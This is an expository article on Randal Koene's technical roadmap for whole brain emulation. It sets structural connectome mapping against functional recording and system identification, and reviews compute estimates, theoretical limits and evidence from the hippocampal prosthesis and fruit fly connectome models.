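# Randal Koene's technical roadmap for whole brain emulation: structure plus function

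## What the roadmap asks for, and why wiring alone is not enough

Whole brain emulation (WBE) is a proposal to build a computer model that reproduces the function of one particular brain by reproducing its internal mechanisms. Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who also trained in electrical engineering and information theory, proposed the term in 2000 and later founded the Carboncopies Foundation, a non-profit organisation devoted to the problem. He holds that an emulation needs both a map of how the brain's neurons connect and measurements of how they respond in living tissue. According to the foundation's newsletter, *Carboncopies Connect* (2025), nobody had validated a working model of any brain by December 2025, even for animals with a few hundred neurons.

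In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) define an emulation as a model that copies a system's internal chain of causes at some chosen level of detail. They call a model that matches only the outputs a simulation. Suppose a system's state x changes by the rule x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), where I is the input, and its output is O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system simulates the first if, given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first if its rule for changing state is also f, allowing for a relabelling of the states. Because brains are noisy and perhaps chaotic, Sandberg and Bostrom require only that the model behave as the original might have behaved under the same noise, rather than match it perfectly from moment to moment.

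*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the distinction with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may capture the writer's style and opinions, but if a friend asks about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it will probably invent one, because a diary holds far less information than the brain that produced it. Recording more of the person's life would not obviously help. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a lifetime of recorded experience and action would contain less than 2 × 10^14 bits, while the brain has at least 10^14 synaptic strengths distributed across a matrix of 10^22 possible connections.

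In *Whole Brain Emulation Within Our Lifetime 1*, a lecture he gave in Moscow that February, Koene (2012) said that such approaches treat the entire person as a black box, modeling its inputs and outputs but ignoring its internal workings. He preferred to make the boxes much smaller, each a single neuron or a piece of one, because neuroscientists understand how a neuron passes on information far better than they understand the strategies of the whole brain.

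Researchers can fill in those boxes partly with structural data, meaning what they can see in preserved tissue. They chemically preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, photograph the slices with an electron microscope and trace each neuron from one slice to the next. This produces a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which, and where. Functional data comes from living tissue. Researchers record it with electrodes or with fluorescent indicators that brighten when a neuron is active, sometimes while stimulating particular cells to see how others react. A connectome can show that one neuron has a synapse, or junction, onto another, but it is much harder to tell from images how strongly the second neuron responds and after what delay.

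### The Oxford report

Koene's insistence on functional recording put him at odds with a document he had helped prepare. In May 2007 he took part in a two-day workshop at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Sandberg and Bostrom published the resulting report in 2008 with the subtitle *A Roadmap*. Their plan is to scan a brain, translate the scan into a software model, and run the model.

In a 2014 interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Luke Muehlhauser asked Koene for his own answers to the report's main questions. Koene replied that the participants largely agreed the report was not a roadmap, because it contained no worked-out theoretical plan by which emulation would be possible and feasible. He said it dealt almost exclusively with acquiring structural data and did not explicitly address system identification, the task of finding a mathematical model of an unknown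 system from its inputs and outputs. In his view, one cannot decide how much detail an emulation needs without system identification.

Much of the text supports him. Sandberg and Bostrom state that the methods they discuss capture only the tissue's physical structure, not its activity. In their chapter on interpreting scans, they assume image-based methods throughout and set aside the alternative of recording local activity and inferring connections from the correlations. Their plan does not include system identification. They mention recording from living tissue only as a possible complement to the scan in a proposed trial on the visual cortex.

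The charge goes too far if it means that they overlooked the problem. One of their milestones is to demonstrate that researchers can deduce all the relevant functional properties from scan data. Among the main uncertainties, they list how much of the function a given kind of microscope can reveal, and they call estimating a model's parameters from images the hardest and least understood issue in that part of the work. They also propose scanning a system whose workings are already known, to test whether the interpretation recovers them. For this they suggest artificial tissue from NETMORPH, a program Koene had led the creation of, which grows simulated neurons. They present the whole document as a first draft.

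Both sides saw the same gap. Sandberg and Bostrom hoped to close it with better image interpretation, or with scanning methods that also capture chemistry, while Koene wanted to measure the living system. Sandberg and Bostrom's report rates it very unlikely that an emulation must capture the brain's momentary activity at the time of scanning, and Koene told Muehlhauser that he agreed. But he thought researchers might well need a record of how the parts behave in order to derive the rules they follow.

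### Four requirements

In his Moscow lecture, which survives as a blog's transcript, Koene set out what a fuller plan would contain. The first requirement is to choose the model's scope and resolution and to test that choice. Everything below the chosen resolution is treated as a black box, so the choice determines which signals matter. In the interview, Koene compared the brain to an unfamiliar computer chip. An engineer who wants to know what the chip computes checks whether each voltage is above or below a threshold and ignores the heat. For the brain, he favoured spikes, the brief electrical pulses by which most mammalian neurons signal to one another, because their timing affects which memories form and which muscles move. He expected most data to come from one level, with some regions needing a closer look, but acknowledged that this was a hunch. An informal poll at the Oxford workshop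 had produced a similar range of answers, from networks of spiking neurons down to models that track the concentrations of small molecules inside cells.

The second requirement is the structural connectome. Koene argued that the functions of interest emerge from many elements acting together, and that the best way to learn how they act together is to know how they connect. The third requirement is what he called a functional connectome, a description of what each element in the map does. The fourth is a computing platform to run the result.

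Progress on the second and third requirements has differed greatly. Koene (2012) hoped to get functional data from two inventions, which he described in *Whole Brain Emulation Within Our Lifetime 2*, the rest of the same lecture. One was a molecular ticker tape, in which a neuron would record its own electrical activity in DNA that researchers could later sequence. He expected a prototype within a few months and a finished system within a year and a half. The other was a cloud of tiny wireless chips, some the size of a red blood cell, that would draw power from infrared light and relay signals from even smaller sensors among the neurons. He estimated that one sensor for every neuron would take up only about a cubic centimetre in total.

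Thirteen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues found that no method had recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once while resolving every spike. In mice, the best recordings reach about a million neurons, roughly one per cent of the brain, and the imaging technique they use is too slow to catch individual spikes in many types of neuron. Connectomes already exist for whole fruit fly brains, partly because preserved tissue lasts long enough for a laboratory to spend years imaging it, whereas a living brain can be recorded for only minutes or hours and tolerates a limited amount of hardware.

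Koene estimated that the platform would need to perform about 1.2 exaflops, or 1.2 × 10^18 arithmetic operations a second. He based this on the energy the brain uses, the energy one spike uses and the typical number of spikes. He also assumed 10,000 compartments, evidently in each neuron. A compartment is a short piece of the cell that the model represents as one small electrical circuit.

The figure matches the product of 10^11 neurons, 10^4 compartments per neuron, and 1,200 operations per compartment per second. According to a table that Sandberg and Bostrom reproduce, computing one millisecond of the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, the classic description of a spike, takes 1,200 operations. Koene therefore seems to have allowed for roughly one spike a second in each compartment and no computation between spikes. Sandberg and Bostrom assume the computer updates every compartment 10,000 times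 a second, whether or not it is active. For the same number of compartments, they get 10^22 operations a second, about 8,000 times as many. Their estimate for a much simpler model, in which each neuron is little more than a unit that fires, is 10^18, close to Koene's figure.

More recent estimates are lower, but they use simpler neuron models. Zanichelli and colleagues use models with one to five compartments and estimate 0.3 to 4 million operations a second for each mouse neuron, or about 10^14 for the whole mouse brain. At the same rate per neuron, a human brain with roughly 86 billion neurons would need 0.03 to 0.34 exaflops, though this rough extrapolation ignores differences between mouse and human neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues judge that raw speed is no longer the main hardware obstacle. A mouse model needs one to two terabytes of memory, several times what the largest single graphics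 processor holds, so it must be split across processors that exchange signals fast enough to keep up.

### Two shortcuts

In Moscow, Koene considered leaving out each of the two maps and rejected both options, although needing only one would be convenient because the functional connectome is so hard to get.

Koene objected that recording from many neurons at once and inferring their connections from the activity alone, without the anatomy, easily mislabels function. One method of inference, Granger causality, tests statistically whether the past of one signal helps to predict another. If an unrecorded neuron drives two recorded ones, one slightly later than the other, the earlier may appear to cause the later. The recording also captures only what the brain happens to do at the time. A memory that isn't recalled during that period leaves no sign, so to catch everything a brain has stored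 and every way it might respond, one might have to observe it for a very long time, perhaps from birth.

Later work strengthens this objection but also creates a difficulty for Koene. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that different circuits can produce identical activity, and that many sets of parameters can fit the same recordings even when the connectome is known. A wiring map and passive recordings are therefore often not enough. Experimenters also need to stimulate chosen neurons and measure how the others respond, so the third requirement involves more than recording.

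The opposite shortcut is to skip the recording. Researchers would study many neurons of each shape, learn which receptors and transmitters they usually have and how they usually respond, and compile a library that maps each shape to a likely range of parameters. Given a detailed scan of a new brain, they would divide each neuron into compartments, look up the parameters, and hope that the assembled model works.

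Koene saw two ways for this to fail. The library may not be one to one, so that cells of the same shape behave differently, and the measurements contain errors. He said neural networks cope well with random errors, but much less well with errors that are systematic or that accumulate, such as those from a flaw in the slicing knife's edge or from regions where the microscope was slightly out of focus. Adjusting the finished model until it worked would not be feasible, because tuning 100 billion neurons together is too large an optimisation problem, in his view even for a future quantum computer. He proposed instead to break the brain into subsystems small enough to characterise one at a time, using the mathematics of system identification.

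The Oxford report gives mixed evidence on whether the library would be one to one. A synapse's appearance usually indicates whether it excites or inhibits the next cell, and in some classes of neuron, shape and electrical behaviour are closely correlated. But for the much-studied pyramidal cells of the cortex's fifth layer, some studies found a link between shape and firing pattern and others found none. Many synapses are "silent" because they lack a receptor they need to transmit, and they look the same as working synapses in electron micrographs. Stains that mark particular molecules might reveal that receptor, so silent synapses are a stronger argument against a library based on shape alone than against structural data in general. As of 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues still considered inferring function from structure an unsolved problem.

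### The case for a static map

Kenneth Hayworth, a neuroscientist who worked at Harvard on a machine that slices brain tissue and collects the slices on tape, defended the structural route in 2012. He argued that a static map is enough once researchers have correlated structure with function in other brains. On this view, researchers still need functional experiments, but not on the brain they want to emulate. This matters for preserved brains, because researchers can't record their activity even though they can still map their connectomes.

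There is evidence for his position. Sandberg and Bostrom observe that people have recovered with their identity intact from comas, and from near-drowning in cold water that temporarily stopped their brain activity. Whatever holds long-term memories must therefore survive a pause in brain activity, as a physical trace should. But an electron microscope may not show all of that trace, since part of it could lie in receptors or other proteins.

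The limits on recording also favour Hayworth. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recording every neuron in a mammal's brain to remain extremely challenging for the foreseeable future. They recommend learning how structure relates to function in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and then applying that relation to larger brains. This is close to Hayworth's scheme, with molecular labels added. Koene's list of projects for Muehlhauser included finding the limits of such libraries. The disagreement is over the empirical question of whether neurons that look alike under the best available stains also behave enough alike to keep errors from building up across a whole brain.

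Aspirational Neuroscience, a group that Hayworth runs, offers a $100,000 prize that would test part of this. It is for the first demonstration that a non-trivial memory, or another learned function, can be decoded from only a static map of synaptic connections. A mouse's learned fear of a sound would be a candidate. The Brain Preservation Foundation (2019), which supports the structural view, conceded in its account of the prize that the existing evidence was "nowhere near sufficient" and that possible exceptions had already turned up. It cited a 2014 experiment by Johansson and colleagues on cerebellar cells that appear to store the timing of a learned response internally, where a wiring map would miss it.

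As of December 2025 nobody had won the Memory Decoding Prize. The month before, the organisers had given four awards of $25,000 to papers they judged to be leading progress towards the goal. Koene is a partner in the effort, and he and Hayworth were among the hosts when the Carboncopies Foundation's *Nominations for the 2025 Memory Decoding Prize* (2025) invited researchers to discuss the candidate papers. A win would show that wiring can reveal one memory, but not that it can supply every parameter of a running brain. The terms are also unsettled. Experts at the 2025 award event questioned what should count as non-trivial, and whether a winner must also extract from the connectome the circuit the animal itself uses to read the memory. The Carboncopies Foundation and the Brain Preservation Foundation have since begun drafting example studies in several species to show what could qualify.

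## The theory: states, rules of change, and a brain divided into small problems

A running model needs quantities that a wiring map leaves out, and researchers must identify them before they can plan to measure them. Koene set them out in *Fundamentals of Whole Brain Emulation* (2012), published in a special issue of the *International Journal of Machine Consciousness* on mind uploading. The abstract, which is the only part free to read, lists mind state, mind transition functions and transition update functions, but doesn't give their symbols or formal definitions. Researchers must determine all three from measurements of biological tissue.

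A circuit of two neurons illustrates the terms in their ordinary sense. Suppose neuron A has a synapse onto neuron B. The state is B's voltage at a given moment, together with whether either cell is firing. The transition function gives the next state. At each step, B's voltage halves and then, if A fires, rises by the strength of the synapse. When the voltage reaches 1, B fires and its voltage returns to zero. If the strength is 0.6 and B starts at zero, three spikes in a row from A take B's voltage to 0.6, 0.9 and then 1.05, so B fires on the third.

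The transition update function changes the transition function itself, as happens when a circuit learns. Suppose the synapse strengthens by 0.1 whenever a spike from A makes B fire. Once the strength has risen to 0.7, the same train of spikes takes B to 0.7 and then 1.05, so B fires on the second spike.

This split is mathematically optional. If the synapse's strength is counted as part of the state, a single fixed rule, like the f in Sandberg and Bostrom's definition, can cover both firing and learning. The split is useful because the two rules need different measurements. A short recording can show how B responds now, but to find the learning rule, researchers must compare B's responses before and after the synapse changes. A preserved brain might reveal the synapse's strength, but not the rule that changes it. Koene (2012) notes in *Toward Tractable AGI* that most of the mechanisms behind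 memory are invisible in a structural snapshot.

The example moves forward in time steps, as any simulation on a digital computer must. Citing Koene's 2012 work, Linssen and Koene (2025) note in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* that the state is typically well defined only before and after each step. Halving the length of the step usually doubles the computation, but too long a step can make simulated neurons fire together when they should not.

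Koene also claims that an emulation is the actual implementation of a function, based on the circuitry of a specific brain, rather than a possible model of it. Many different circuits could recognise the same face, but an emulation has to copy the one a particular brain uses, including its faults. For example, Linssen and Koene expect the emulation of a dyslexic person to be dyslexic.

This can be true only down to the chosen resolution. Inside each black box, any rule that gives the right outputs will do, so at that level the emulation is still only a possible model. The claim also requires data that single out one circuit. Carboncopies' *Inverse Problem*, a page of the foundation's online roadmap, describes emulation as a search for a model that reproduces what researchers have observed. Such problems often have several solutions. According to the page, external observations are enough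 to match behaviour, but reproducing experience also requires attention to internal structure and states.

### From a behaviour to a transfer function

In *Toward Tractable AGI*, written for a conference on artificial general intelligence, Koene presented the brain as a working example whose built-in shortcuts make general intelligence practical. To model the brain, researchers first choose the behaviour they want to explain, such as recognising objects, making decisions or, most ambitiously, conscious awareness. This keeps the model manageable, because it only has to include what affects that behaviour.

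The next step is to choose which signals to model. Neural tissue can respond to electric currents, temperature, pressure, sound and electromagnetic fields. In *Scope and Resolution in Neural Prosthetics*, Koene (2006) had asked whether a substitute for neurons need only preserve their inputs and outputs, or must also reproduce the effects of temperature, oxygen and other chemicals. In 2012 he proposed ranking the signals by experiment. Most seem to be lost in noise, while spikes appear to carry the dominant information. The eyes and ears send signals to the brain as trains of spikes. Spike timing also affects memory, because whether a synapse strengthens depends on which of its two neurons fired first and by how much. A model that predicts spike times may therefore be a good first version.

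Koene treats this as an assumption to test. Cells other than neurons might have states that matter, and neurons may influence one another without spiking. The choice also depends on the animal. As he told Muehlhauser, the neurons of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* communicate with voltages below the threshold for a spike.

The remaining step is to find the transfer function, the rule by which a black box turns its inputs and current state into outputs and a new state. Koene's main example of a method is the discretized Volterra series, which a laboratory had already used in a prosthesis for the hippocampus, a region important for memory. For one input x and one output y, with a memory of m time steps, the series begins:

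y(t) = h₀ + Σᵢ h₁(i) x(t−i) + Σᵢ Σⱼ h₂(i, j) x(t−i) x(t−j) + …

The indices i and j each run from 1 to m, and x is 1 when the input neuron fires and 0 when it does not. The sets of coefficients h₀, h₁ and h₂ are the kernels. The constant h₀ is the output when there has been no recent input, and h₁(i) is the effect of a spike i steps ago. The second-order kernel h₂ holds the effect of two spikes beyond the sum of their separate effects. For example, if a spike one step ago contributes 0.3 and a spike three steps ago contributes 0.1, but the two together contribute 0.6, the h₂ terms for that pair add the remaining 0.2. Higher-order kernels do the same for three or more spikes. A modeller can predict whether the output neuron fires by comparing y with a threshold.

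Koene also points to a technique by Aurel Lazar and Yevgeniy Slutskiy, who treat a neuron as a filter followed by a device that turns the filtered signal into spikes. Their channel identification machines approximate the filter to any desired precision.

Fixed kernels cannot represent lasting learning. If the memory covers 20 steps, a spike 21 steps ago has no effect on the output, and extending the memory to cover years would add far more coefficients than anyone could measure. The practical alternative is to use the transition update function to change the kernels with experience. In the two-neuron circuit, this function would raise the h₁ coefficients each time a spike from A made B fire.

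### Many small boxes

Koene considers it entirely unfeasible to model a whole brain as one black box, at least if the model must reproduce internal states as well as behaviour. Every output might depend on every combination of past inputs, and the outputs alone do not reveal which internal arrangement produced them. Haspel, Boyden and colleagues (2023) similarly argue in *To reverse engineer an entire nervous system* that even for *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, it is essentially impossible to use behaviour, or even ongoing neural activity, to estimate how neurons interact.

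Koene therefore divides the brain into many boxes that communicate. Researchers need boxes small enough to characterise, enough data on each box's inputs and outputs, and a map of the connections between them. The connectome provides the routes that spikes take. Researchers may also have to model the surrounding medium to account for chemicals that diffuse between cells.

If each box is one compartment of a neuron, images help set its parameters, because researchers can estimate electrical resistance and capacitance from the compartment's length and radius. They must then use recordings to set and test the remaining parameters, which describe how strongly inputs change the cell's voltage, what happens when the voltage reaches the threshold, and how the cell recovers after a spike.

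Koene uses the term "reference points" for the places where researchers measure activity. When there are fewer reference points than boxes, the data may not determine the parameters. Suppose box A drives box B, B drives box C, each connection multiplies the signal by a fixed factor, and researchers record only A and C. If C's signal is six times A's, the factors could be 2 and 3, 1 and 6, or any other pair whose product is 6. Longer recordings of A and C wouldn't identify the right pair, but one recording of B would. A model with the wrong pair would predict C correctly until B received a signal from somewhere else.

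In larger groups, many more arrangements can fit the same measurements, so researchers need more and longer recordings to rule out the wrong ones. Koene therefore wants reference points almost as dense as the boxes. Magnetic resonance imaging is too coarse to tune the parameters, but researchers could use it to check whether the finished model produces a plausible virtual scan.

### What wiring saves, and what it leaves unknown

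An invented network of 1,000 neurons illustrates how much the map of connections helps. Each neuron's output depends on the last 20 time steps, with kernels up to the second order. If that output may depend on the past of any neuron in the network, including its own, the model of each neuron has 1,000 × 20 = 20,000 past values to consider. It needs one constant, 20,000 first-order coefficients and 20,000 × 20,001 / 2 second-order coefficients, counting each pair once, for a total of about 200 million.

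Now suppose a wiring map shows that each neuron has only 10 inputs. That leaves 200 past values per neuron, so the number of coefficients for each neuron falls to 1 + 200 + 20,100 = 20,301. The total for the whole network falls from about 200 billion to about 20 million.

The map does this by setting nearly all the coefficients to zero. Researchers must still find the values of the rest, which can be slow with passive recording. If each step lasts a millisecond and each input fires at random about once a second, two given inputs will spike at two given delays about once every 17 minutes. Recording each such pair of spikes ten times on average would take nearly three hours. If researchers can stimulate the inputs, they can produce the pairs on demand.

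Real neurons are harder to model. Haspel and colleagues note that each neuron in a rodent's cortex receives input from thousands of others. With 5,000 inputs, the same formula gives about 5 billion coefficients for a single neuron, far more than in the example without a map. Even one neuron may therefore be too large a box for a general Volterra series. Researchers would have to use smaller boxes or assume more about the form of the rule, as the Hodgkin–Huxley equations do.

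Some of the zeros may also be wrong. Neurons influence one another through chemicals released outside synapses and through glia, the non-neuronal cells of the nervous system. A model restricted to the mapped synapses would omit these effects, and the fitting procedure might then attribute them to the wrong connections. According to Haspel and colleagues, the synaptic wiring of *C. elegans* predicts its neural activity poorly.

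Getting both kinds of data from the same brain is also difficult in practice. To read the molecular ticker tape that Koene had described in Moscow, researchers would extract DNA from the cell bodies, which would leave no tissue for the electron microscope. Koene suggests they might scan the slices first if they preserved the brain with special care. Tiny wireless probes could stay in the tissue during the scan, but they might drift beforehand, so researchers would need to check their positions often. He recommends testing the whole process on small nervous systems and virtual tissue, because researchers can't easily tell which difficulties are serious until someone has worked through every step.

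### Nicolelis's objection

Muehlhauser presented Koene with an objection from the neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis, who holds that no computer can emulate a brain. Nicolelis believes the most important features of consciousness result from "unpredictable, nonlinear interactions among billions of cells".

Koene replied that this was a wild claim without evidence. He asked how Nicolelis could know that it mattered whether the interactions took place among biological cells or the components of an emulation. He also argued that brains have extensive mechanisms that keep them predictable, since their regions could not otherwise cooperate. Neurons fire in bursts, groups of them carry the same signal, and rhythms coordinate their activity. He added that no copy is infinitely precise, but digital audio still captures what listeners care about.

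Koene's argument on computability is the stronger one. The second-order kernel already describes a nonlinear interaction, which a computer calculates by multiplication. Dividing the brain into boxes does not discard the interactions between them, because the model reconnects the boxes. The interactions should reappear when the model runs, provided that researchers have found all the important signals and measured each box over the range of inputs it receives in the intact brain.

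Unpredictability causes more trouble because, if small differences grow quickly, even an excellent model will soon diverge from the brain it copies, much as two weather forecasts diverge when they start from slightly different measurements. That doesn't make the brain incomputable, and *Fundamentals of Whole Brain Emulation*, like Sandberg and Bostrom's report, doesn't require a perfect match. But it makes an emulation harder to check. A mismatch in one trial could come from an error in the model or from noise in the brain, so researchers would have to compare many trials. Koene's point about redundancy is a reason to expect the brain to tolerate some error, though he did not tell Muehlhauser how much.

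### Exponentially many experiments

*An Algorithmic Barrier to Neural Circuit Understanding* (Ramaswamy, 2019) raises a more precise challenge with a proof that the number of experiments needed to understand a circuit fully can grow exponentially with its number of neurons.

The proof concerns one animal, one behaviour and a yes-or-no test of whether the animal performed it. It assumes that the experimenter knows the connectome and can record, stimulate or silence any neurons. An earlier version, *A Procedural Roadblock to Mechanistic Understanding of Neural Circuits* (Ramaswamy, 2018), also assumes that the experimenter can return the circuit to exactly the same state before every trial. Full understanding here means a description from which one can quickly answer certain questions, such as what is the smallest set of neurons that still produces the behaviour when all the others are silent,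 and which neurons the behaviour cannot do without.

Ramaswamy turns a problem known to be hard in general into a neural circuit. The problem is to tell whether a large group of people contains k who all know one another. The circuit has one neuron for each person and a two-way connection for each pair who know each other, plus a sensory neuron, a motor neuron and two helper neurons. Ramaswamy sets the synaptic responses so that k people all know one another exactly when their k neurons and the four extra ones can together produce the behaviour, and no smaller subset of them can. A fast way to analyse every circuit would therefore solve this problem quickly, along with hundreds of others for which no one has found a fast solution despite decades of trying. Most computer scientists believe this is impossible, a conjecture written as P ≠ NP.

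The result describes the worst case. Some circuits are this hard to understand, but the proof doesn't show that real brains contain them, although Ramaswamy warns that the hard circuits look rather simple. The exponential figure also needs a stronger assumption than the P ≠ NP stated in the paper, something like the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about the same class of problems. P ≠ NP rules out only methods whose total work grows as a polynomial, such as the square or cube of the number of neurons. The total work includes the calculations between experiments, so the proof doesn't exclude a method that uses few experiments followed by an enormous computation.

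Dividing the brain avoids the theorem because Koene wants to build an emulation, which requires researchers to learn how each box responds but not which sets of boxes are sufficient for a behaviour. In the invented network, the number of coefficients grows only in proportion to the number of neurons, as long as each neuron keeps 10 inputs. Ramaswamy points out that the hard questions would remain hard even for someone who already had an exact simulation of the whole brain. Researchers could therefore emulate a brain and still be unable to explain it fully.

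This solution depends on measuring the boxes separately. Where reference points are sparse, researchers must fit many boxes at once, and Linssen and Koene acknowledge that the time needed for a good fit increases drastically with the number of interacting variables.

A time limit applies more directly to Koene's plan. Ramaswamy observes that most of the animals compared in the paper have more neurons than seconds in an average life, so a one-second experiment on each neuron, one after another, would take longer than the animal's life. Someone who lives to 80 has about 2.5 billion seconds and roughly 86 billion neurons, or 34 neurons for every second of life. Researchers would have to test a great many boxes at once, with far denser recording and stimulation than anyone has achieved in a mammal.

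For *C. elegans*, Haspel and colleagues propose to spread the work over many animals. Covering every pairwise stimulation would take about 90,000 combinations, and one experimental setup could test about 50,000 worms a year. They can pool the results because the same identifiable neurons recur from worm to worm, although researchers disagree about how much individuals vary. Human brains can't be matched neuron by neuron in this way. Data from other people could show how a type of neuron usually behaves, but Koene's definition requires the implementation in one specific brain.

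## Evidence from real nervous systems

### A prosthesis for the hippocampus

Researchers have fitted transfer functions to individual human brains, though only to a small sample of neurons in one region. Koene's main example is the memory prosthesis developed by the biomedical engineer Theodore Berger and his colleagues. He told Muehlhauser that the prosthesis was a proof of principle for system identification, and that the roadmap is about applying that method to the whole brain, one feasible part at a time.

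The prosthesis works in the hippocampus, where neurons in the CA3 region send spikes to neurons in the neighbouring CA1 region. The researchers record from both regions while the subject does a memory task. They fit a model, based on the Volterra series, that uses the recent spikes of the recorded CA3 neurons to predict when each recorded CA1 neuron should fire. A stimulator can then deliver pulses to CA1 in the predicted pattern. In principle, such a device could carry a signal past a damaged connection.

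Berger's collaborators tested the method in epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus for medical reasons. Patients saw an image and, after a delay, had to pick it out from several others. Hampson, Song and colleagues reported in 2018 that stimulation based on a model fitted to each patient, delivered while the patient first viewed the image, improved performance by 37 per cent on this task and by 35 per cent on a later recognition test. A 2024 trial by the same collaboration used fixed stimulation patterns meant to strengthen memory for particular kinds of image, and its results were more mixed. Memory changed significantly in about 22 per cent of the combinations of patient and image type, and worsened in roughly a third of those.

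Helping memory in this way is much easier than replacing tissue. The patients still had their own CA3 and CA1, and the stimulation only nudged living cells towards a useful pattern while the rest of the hippocampus stored and retrieved the memory. To show that a model can replace a region, researchers would have to silence that region and check that the rest of the brain works as before in every task the region contributes to.

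The prosthesis also supports only half of Koene's case. It shows that recordings can yield a useful model of a small box, but not that a larger model needs a connectome as well. Its designers knew that CA3 projects to CA1, but they didn't need a map of individual synapses.

### Recording tools

Extending Berger's method to a whole brain would take far more reference points than electrodes can provide. Koene devoted his second paper of 2012, *Experimental Research in Whole Brain Emulation*, to the need for new ways to measure living brains. His Moscow lecture, transcribed on a blog under the heading *Global 2045* (2012), gives more detail on the molecular ticker tape and the wireless chips.

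Groups at MIT, Harvard and Northwestern were working on the ticker tape, which would log a neuron's activity in DNA. So was Halcyon Molecular, where Koene was director of analysis from 2010 to 2012. His longest estimate was 18 months, which ended in August 2013. The list of projects he gave Muehlhauser in 2014 did not include the ticker tape. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues divided current recording methods into optical and electrical, neither of which stores spikes in DNA.

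Koene set no deadline for the wireless probes, saying only that the chips would be made "eventually". He calculated that a chip 8 micrometres across, small enough to sit in a blood vessel, could hold about 2,300 transistors, as many as Intel's 4004 processor. The wireless prototype he cited, from the University of California, Berkeley, measured 126 micrometres in 2014, about 16 times the width of the proposed chip.

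Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that conventional methods collect data about a hundred times faster than in 2008, counting both the number of neurons and the sampling speed. Coverage is highest in the larval zebrafish, at about 80 per cent of the brain. Schons reports in *Building Brains on a Computer* that the best recordings of the worm *C. elegans* capture about half its neurons when it is held still and less than a third when it can move. Fruit fly recordings reach tens of thousands of the brain's roughly 140,000 neurons. Coverage in the mouse is still about one per cent, and human recordings come from tiny areas in patients who need electrodes for clinical reasons.

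Most of these large recordings use calcium indicators, which typically yield 1 to 30 measurements per neuron each second. Schons estimates that following every neuron in a mouse would take 14 billion measurements a second. Measuring a million cells 20 times a second, roughly the present limit, gives 20 million, one seven-hundredth of that number.

### Activity and wiring from the same tissue

Two papers published in *Nature* in 2011 combined structural and functional data on a small scale. In one, Briggman, Helmstaedter and Denk used calcium imaging to find which direction of motion certain cells in a mouse retina preferred, then reconstructed the same tissue with an electron microscope. These cells are inhibited by starburst cells, whose branches spread out in all directions. They found that each motion-sensitive cell gets most of these inhibitory connections from branches that point opposite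 to its preferred direction.

In *Global 2045*, Koene said that Briggman's team had used the reconstruction to predict what the cells would be sensitive to, and had then verified the prediction. That makes the result sound more like a blind test than it was. The main finding was a correlation between wiring and a property the team had already measured, and they needed the recordings to discover it. Researchers who know the correlation can estimate a similar cell's preferred direction from its wiring. Koene added that this works "when you know a lot about the system". But a running model needs each cell's whole transfer function, not just its preferred direction.

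In the other paper, Bock and colleagues did the same for a patch of mouse visual cortex. They measured which stripe orientation each neuron preferred, then traced part of the network. Inhibitory neurons received input from nearby excitatory neurons with a broad range of preferences, as earlier physiological experiments had suggested. The wiring therefore revealed something about how the circuit pools signals, but an inhibitory cell's inputs did not indicate one clear preference.

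The MICrONS project scaled this design up to a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, about 0.2 per cent of the brain. According to the Carboncopies Foundation, researchers imaged the activity of excitatory neurons while the mouse watched natural and artificial scenes. They then cut and photographed the same tissue, reconstructed the cells and matched each recorded neuron to its place in the wiring map. The volume contains about 120,000 neurons, and software detected 523 million synapses. People have so far proofread only a small fraction of the neurons.

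MICrONS comes close to the pair of maps Koene asks for but falls short of what he would need for system identification. It maps the wiring of inhibitory neurons but has no matching recordings of their activity. Many inputs arrive from outside the cubic millimetre, where nobody was recording, and calcium imaging blurs the timing of spikes. The researchers also did not stimulate individual neurons.

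### Fly models built mainly from wiring

The best evidence against Koene's insistence on recording comes from two models of the fruit fly. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) simulated 127,400 neurons using a connectome of an adult fly's brain. Every neuron follows the same leaky integrate-and-fire rule. A neuron's voltage rests at −52 millivolts, and each spike from another neuron pushes it up or down in proportion to the number of synapses between them. The voltage leaks back towards rest, but if it reaches −45 millivolts first, the neuron fires. With the published values, a single spike would have to arrive through about 160 synapses to make a resting neuron fire, so several spikes usually have to add up.

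Software had predicted each connection's neurotransmitter from the electron microscope images, and the neurotransmitter determines whether the connection excites or inhibits. The only free parameter was the strength of a single synapse, and the other electrical constants came from earlier experiments and models. This approach is close to Hayworth's proposal to combine a static map with knowledge gained from other animals.

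To test the model, Shiu and colleagues activated the simulated sugar-sensing neurons and watched MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's proboscis, or feeding tube. MN9 fired in every run. When they shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only 1 of 100 runs, so the result depended on the fly's actual wiring.

They also used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies, and compared the results with the model's predictions. The model predicted that 11 types would make the proboscis extend, and 10 of them did. It predicted that the other 95 would have no effect, but 4 of them had one. The model was therefore right about 95 per cent of the types, but always predicting "no effect" would have been right about 87 per cent, because only 14 types had any effect. Across all 164 predictions that the team could test, 91 per cent agreed with experiment, or 84 per cent without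 the light-activation screen.

Some of the successes were new discoveries. The model predicted that a group of taste neurons thought to attract flies would instead suppress feeding unless the sugar was strong, and both predictions held in living flies. But because every simulated neuron is silent until something excites it, the model cannot show what happens when one inhibitory neuron quiets another that is normally active. It therefore missed a cell type called Phantom, which probably triggers feeding in that way. A wiring map doesn't give each neuron's resting activity, but a recording could. The model also failed on a cell type that seems to signal with neuropeptides, chemicals that can act beyond the synapse.

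In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) modelled 45,669 neurons of 64 types in the fly's motion-vision pathways. They assumed that all cells of a type behave alike, which reduced the unknowns to 734 parameters. They set these parameters by training the network to detect motion in video, without using any recordings of neural activity, and then compared the result with measurements from 26 earlier studies.

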